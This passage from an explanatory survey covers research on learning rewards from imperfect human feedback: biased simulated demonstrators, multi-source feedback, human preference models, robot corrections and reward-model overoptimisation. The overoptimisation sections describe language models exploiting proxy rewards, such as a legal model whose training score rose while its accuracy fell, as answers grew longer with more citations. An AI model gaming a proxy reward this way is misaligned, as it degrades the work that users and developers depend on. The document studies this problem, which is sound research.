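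Freedman and colleagues drew most of the option sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a fifth grid, they modelled a natural misunderstanding in which the person takes "goal" to mean the end and so considers only paths that end at the goal. The robot's set contained one additional path, which avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and this difference alone caused a regret of 0.67.

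### Errors that start small

Hong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each bias from zero to test whether a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the inferred reward, as their positive theorem predicts. Their first environments were three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping place worth 1. Every move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. The learner was given all the rewards except the goal's, for which it tried 64 values between 1 and 4. It assumed a noisily optimal person who plans with the soft values of the MCE model.

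One kind of simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping and set out for the goal too readily. Another discounted the future too heavily and settled for the stopping place. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, but less than proportionally. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. The same misjudgment of the slipping risk caused the largest error in the grid where it changed behaviour the most.

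The next test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner used 10,000 observations of play to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. It modeled the human as a neural network trained to land almost perfectly. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or had stopped training early, like people still learning the game. Errors in the inferred position were again small when the players' behavior diverged little from the model.

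Hong and colleagues then replaced the simulated bias with a bias taken from people. Ten volunteers played a simplified version of the game, and a network learned to imitate their pooled play. The volunteers tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's human model followed the imitation network with probability α and the near-perfect player otherwise. As α increased, the divergence and the error in the pad's position fell together, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward. The result was similar when they kept the near-perfect model fixed and mixed the human play into the demonstrations instead.

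This is the most realistic bias in these experiments, but the improvement in the human model is artificial. Mixing in the imitation network moves the model directly towards the behaviour that generated the data, and the model matches it exactly at α = 1. A psychologist who corrects one bias and overlooks another might not get steadily closer to real behaviour. Pooling ten players also removes the differences between them.

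Chan and colleagues found that a wrong human model can be worse than no data, while Hong and colleagues found only moderate errors. Part of the difference comes from how error is measured. A learner that is almost certain the goal is worth 2.9 when it is worth 3 has a tiny squared error but a huge log loss. The biases also differed in strength. Many of those Chan and colleagues simulated were strong, whereas Hong and colleagues were mainly interested in weak ones.

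Neither result contradicts the negative theorems. The short-sighted people in the grids of Hong and colleagues have a different discount factor from the one the learner assumes, but only the value of the goal can change, and it can't be wrong by more than 2. These limits rule out the large cancelling rewards that Skalse and Abate's results rely on. None of the simulated biases resembles the quirk in Hong and colleagues' negative theorem. The experiments support the view that ordinary biases do limited harm when the reward class is very small, but they do not show how quickly the harm grows as the class gets larger.

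### Several kinds of feedback with the wrong noise levels

A learner that uses several kinds of feedback might detect when one of them is misleading. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. In a stop, the supervisor interrupts a program that has made too many bad moves. Each kind of feedback has its own human model, and the method combines them by Bayesian inference with neural networks.

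The experiments used only simulated feedback, in three 10-by-10 grids. The learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 observations of whether and when the supervisor stopped the program, and one demonstration. The feedback was then made much less reliable than the learner assumed. The person giving comparisons had β = 0.01 when the learner assumed 5, and the demonstrator had β = 0.1 when it assumed 10. The ratings contained extra noise, and the supervisor was much slower to intervene than the learner assumed.

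The table shows the true return of the resulting policy, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100. The arrows show the change when the learner uses only the kind of feedback named in the row. When the learner used all four kinds of feedback with correct noise levels, the scores were 100, 100 and 95.

| Feedback with the wrong noise level | Used alone: cliff grid | Used alone: sparse grid | Used alone: trap grid | All four used: cliff | All four used: sparse | All four used: trap |
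|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 | 78 → 43 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 | 47 → 43 | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 59 → 30 | 60 → 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 90 → 20 | 46 → 46 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All four | – | – | – | 43 | 50 | 54 |

With ten runs per cell, the standard errors reach 17 points, but the main pattern is clear. Combining the sources protects the learner against bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not against a bad demonstration. In two of the grids, one nearly random demonstration did about as much damage as making all four sources unreliable. The learner treats each step of a demonstration as an expert's considered choice, so the demonstration outweighs hundreds of other observations. The combined learner also had far more data than any of the others, which probably explains some of its robustness.

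These results are consistent with the theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because that theorem assumes unlimited data. When one segment of behaviour is better than another by 1 per step, a person with β = 0.01 prefers it 50.25% of the time, while the learner's model predicts 99.3%. With enough comparisons, the learner would infer rewards 500 times too small but still rank everything correctly. With only 64, it treats nearly random choices as reliable judgments.

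Using several sources also weakens the theorem's protection. If the comparisons imply rewards 500 times smaller than the demonstrations do, no single reward function fits both, so the learner has to compromise between them.

### A reward model in the role of the human

A language model's responses are too varied for anyone to write down a true reward for them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They had it compare pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends this substitution by arguing that a small model imitating a large one is like a large model imitating a person,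 whose "reward model" is larger still.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, two simple formulas described the average gold score. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest,

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

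R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the β of the human models. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

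The fall in the gold score also suggests that the proxy's errors are not just independent, normally distributed noise. If they were, selecting for a high proxy score would always raise the gold score too, only by less than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then reward absurdly long ones.

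These experiments test a limited reward class and limited data, but leave the human model almost correct. The gold model's score is the true reward by definition, and the gold model always prefers the response it scores higher, so its labels contain no bias. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that real labels can differ from what people actually want. The gold curve does not capture this error.

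### Later studies with gold rewards

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

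Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

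Their theory treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Given a limit K on the KL divergence, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because the best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since allowing a divergence much above log(pM) brings no further guaranteed gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

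With growth this slow, remedying the problem with data takes a very large number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. By the fitted curve, the same gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. That figure is uncertain because growth in proportion to log M fits the smallest proxy almost as well and would require only 150 million.

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of prompts along with the number of comparisons, so the benefit may come partly from variety. They also measured the peak, which a developer can reach only by knowing when to stop. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse 33.6% of the labels. But the noise followed the Bradley–Terry model that the proxies assume, so this tested noisy data under a correct human model.

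Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the language model changes, so that the data cover the behaviour that optimisation produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the optimisation into k rounds, with a new proxy each time, would add βd log k to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The smaller gains in later rounds broadly agree with the prediction, because log k rises by 0.69 in the second round and only 0.29 in the fourth.

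Wolf and colleagues found that training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original language model in each round was safe but limited progress. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Other studies replace the learned reward with a score that a developer designs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model earned reward for medical answers that met written criteria. On a separate set of difficult medical questions, its gold score rose to 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score it was trained on kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

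In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model for legal reasoning got worse almost from the start. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected only 4. The answers became longer and contained more citations. The early rise in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed is therefore not guaranteed when the training reward tracks the truth poorly.

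A small numerical model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) isolates two other influences, the location of the errors and the method of optimisation. It compares two proxies, each with a largest error of 0.9, one of which overrates rare, bad outputs. When a KL-penalised policy optimised this proxy, the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as the penalty weakened. With best-of-n selection, the true reward reached 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. A method that could adjust only one parameter of the policy ended with a true reward of 0.60.

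The other proxy overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, the restricted method ended with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. Limiting the optimiser protected against errors in rare outputs but not against this error in a common one. A developer who tested ordinary outputs would have a good chance of finding an error like this one, but would rarely see errors in rare outputs.

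## Experiments with real people

Volunteers make mistakes that no researcher programmed, but nobody can observe their true reward functions. Most researchers therefore tell volunteers what counts as success in a game or household task, as with the ten Lunar Lander players, and treat that as the true reward. These studies show how people pursue goals that researchers set for them. People may be less consistent about their own goals, which they have never had to put into numbers.

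Other studies assign no reward and measure only how well a human model predicts people's choices. A model with the wrong reward can also predict well, so a good score is limited evidence that the reward is right.

### Reward collected or regret

When people compare fragments of behaviour, most learners assume that they add up the reward in each fragment, which is called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge fragments by regret, the expected return that the actions gave up:

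regret = Σₜ [ V⋆(sₜ) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where V⋆(s) is the value of the best action in state s. The log-odds of preferring one fragment to another are then the second fragment's regret minus the first's.

Suppose the commuter compares two one-step fragments. In the first she buys bread, and in the second she walks from the junction to the restaurant entrance, where the fragment ends. Their partial returns are 2 and 0, so the usual model predicts that she prefers the first 88% of the time. But buying bread has a regret of 0.7 and walking to the entrance has none, so the regret model predicts that she prefers the walk 67% of the time. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall, one about to crash and the other escaping with a scrape. The car about to crash has the higher partial return because it has not lost anything yet.

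To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2. Coins and roadblocks changed these amounts slightly. After practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short route fragments, mostly three moves long. They removed people who misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

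The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore predicted better, but neither model predicted well. A loss of 0.57 means that the model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of 57%, and a loss of 0.62 means 54%. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the fragment that left the van in a better position, which is more direct evidence that they consider more than the reward collected.

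The worse model did not always produce a worse policy. With about 90 preferences or fewer, learners that assumed regret found a nearly optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both kinds of learner always found one. The theory of potential shaping helps to explain this. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting, a fragment's regret is

V⋆(start) − partial return − V⋆(end).

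Someone who minimises regret judges by a shaped version of the reward, with V⋆ as the potential. A learner that mistakes this shaped reward for the true reward still ranks policies correctly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake because many projects train on real people's preferences while assuming that those preferences reflect partial return.

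If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison under the partial-return model. This ambiguity remains harmful because a van that gains 1 per move instead of losing 1 does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues therefore collected extra pairs in which one fragment ended early. Without those pairs, learners that assumed partial return did worse than a van moving at random.

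The two models make the same predictions for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the difference between them matters when people judge part of a longer task.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A developer can try to make people behave more like the human model instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They displayed each fragment's partial return or regret next to it, trained people to judge by one of the two, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage judgments by partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage judgments by regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making.

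The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended rule. In each cell, the first figure is for the control group and the second is for the group with the change.

| Change | People per group | Intended rule: partial return | Intended rule: regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people in one game, then test them in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
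| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret matched more answers than partial return did, which supports the earlier finding. This also left less room for the interventions to increase agreement with regret. Displaying the quantity worked for both rules, but it requires the true reward, so a developer could not do it in practice. Training people is feasible, and changing the question takes almost no effort. The significance tests for training and for the new question treat each answer as a separate observation, although each group's answers came from only nine or ten people, so the tests probably overstate how certain the effects are.

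Developers benefit from these changes if the learned reward improves, and most of the changes did lead to nearly optimal policies more often. One exception was training people to judge by partial return in the delivery game. They followed the rule much more closely than the control group, but learners did worse with their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the partial-return model, since answers can fit a model better and still contain less information about the reward.

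In the second game, by contrast, training did not make the answers fit the regret model better, but the learned rewards improved anyway. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these improvements from graphs, without a statistical test, so some may be due to chance.

People also did not always agree with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained to judge by partial return in the delivery game rated their agreement at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. The interface asked them which path had the highest "score so far", which they could work out by arithmetic once they had been taught the scores. A person's own values don't come with scores to add up, so if training changed her answers, a developer could not check whether she was expressing the same values more clearly or had replaced them with the rule.

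In the second game, people trained to judge by regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained to judge by partial return, and rated themselves worse at applying the rule. Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the delivery game with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which path people would prefer to start with. They wanted people to count the reward collected and the prospects at the end, including good or bad luck. Instead, people's preferences shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

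Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded 19 of the 49 people in the delivery game's training study and 33 of the 60 in the question study from their analysis, mainly for poor understanding or inattention. In the training study, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but 1 of 11 from the group trained to judge by regret. The longer training may have taught people the game better, but the uneven exclusions also mean that the groups may have differed in other ways.

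Such influences also affect ordinary annotation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it norms they wanted it to have.

### Does a single score explain people's choices?

Both partial return and regret normally come with the Bradley–Terry assumption. Pukdee and colleagues proved that if this assumption is false, training finds the closest preferences that scores can express. Xing tested the assumption on Chatbot Arena votes and rejected it, but the misfit was small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after a rough correction for sampling noise. The result holds if the minimum number of votes per pair of language models is 50 or 200 instead of 100, but it disappears if ties count as half a win and rarely compared pairs are included. No particular cycle of models stands out, so the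 evidence comes from many small inconsistencies.

Differences between people could cause such inconsistencies even if everyone followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. This avoids the problem of the unobservable reward, because the right answer can be calculated from the angles. The fitted curves imply that when one bar was better by one step, the least sensitive person chose it 61% of the time and the most sensitive person chose it 94% of the time.

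Suppose these two people supply equal numbers of votes on three options with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Together they prefer the first option to the second 77% of the time, and the second to the third also 77% of the time. If a single set of scores explained both percentages, they would prefer the first to the third 92% of the time, but they do so only 85% of the time. The ranking is still correct in this example, but no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

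Xing also used the bars to compare the information in choices and response times. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could record response times, but they would need to interpret them carefully, because a slow answer may mean that two responses are almost equally good or that a large difference is hard to see. People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer, though looking longer may be a result of the choice as well as a cause.

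Passing a Bradley–Terry test would not show that the scores measure what people value. If every annotator adds the same bonus to any answer in a familiar format, the choices fit the model perfectly, and the bonus becomes part of the learned reward.

### When no hypothesis explains the person

The person may also care about something that is missing from the reward class. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) made a robot arm learn less when none of its hypotheses explained what a person did. They estimated β, the reliability of a Boltzmann-rational person, together with the reward weights θ. If the person's behaviour looks unreliable under every θ, the class probably lacks something the person cares about.

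The commuter in the earlier example always chooses the quiet 15-minute route over routes of 10 and 20 minutes, and the robot's only feature is time. Whether the robot assumes that she likes short routes or long ones, her choice has a probability of 1/3 if β = 0, but only 0.7% if β = 1, with time in minutes. The robot therefore concludes that β is close to 0. At β = 0 both hypotheses make the same predictions, so her choice does not change the robot's belief about whether she likes short routes. If β were fixed at a high value, the robot would have to treat the same choice as strong evidence even between hypotheses that differed only slightly.

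In the first test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model used three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The robot compared each demonstration with 1,500 other possible movements, using 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Bobu and colleagues fixed the length of θ so that its scale could not be confused with β.

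When they asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it found low values of β for every combination of weights. But from a different starting position, some movements away from the body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were avoiding the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go undetected when a known feature explains the same behaviour.

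The second method works while the robot is moving. When a person pushes the arm, the robot responds in four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and calculates how the features it knows about would change.
2. It finds the weakest push, u⋆, that would have changed those features equally.
3. It compares u⋆ with the actual push u by calculating β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u⋆‖²)), where k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on the person's effort.
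4. It converts β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, also taking into account how much the features changed, and updates the weights by θ_new = θ_old − αp(Φ_bent − Φ_planned).

Here Φ is the list of feature totals for a path and α sets the speed of learning. For seven joints, λ = 1 and a push of strength 10, β̂ is 1.76 if a push of 9.9 would have been enough, but 0.036 if a push of 2 would have been enough. A person who pushes straight down to bring the cup closer to the table wastes little effort. If she instead twists the robot's hand to straighten the cup, she may lower it slightly by accident, but a much weaker push would have lowered it just as much. The robot then keeps its weights almost unchanged, whereas under the usual method, with p = 1, it would learn that she wants the cup lower.

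To set the conversion from β̂ to p, Bobu and colleagues assigned aims to 12 more people and recorded their corrections. The β̂ estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature. Another 12 people then corrected the robot in four tasks, with both the new method and the usual one. They had to lower a cup or straighten a tilted one, and in half the tasks the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting.

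When the feature was missing, the new method kept the robot's path significantly closer to the right one (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, though a study of 12 people could miss a small loss. The method limits the damage from a missing feature but does not teach the robot to keep the cup upright. The calibration used people's corrections to the same kinds of features as the test, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a feature nobody had thought of.

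An erratic person can also produce a low β. If the commuter picked one of the three routes at random each day, the robot would again estimate β at 0. A random chooser would have about a 1 in 59,000 chance of taking the middle route ten times in a row, so her consistency is evidence of a missing feature, but the estimate of β does not use it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a reward class that is too small from an incorrect Boltzmann model. A richer class makes detection harder, because some hypothesis is more likely to fit any single demonstration. They expect that a robot would then need many varied demonstrations to rule out every wrong hypothesis.

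Even when people are assigned an objective, they may not pursue exactly that one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path. The best path by that measure drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as noise, and it could clearly identify their aim only after combining all 12 demonstrations.
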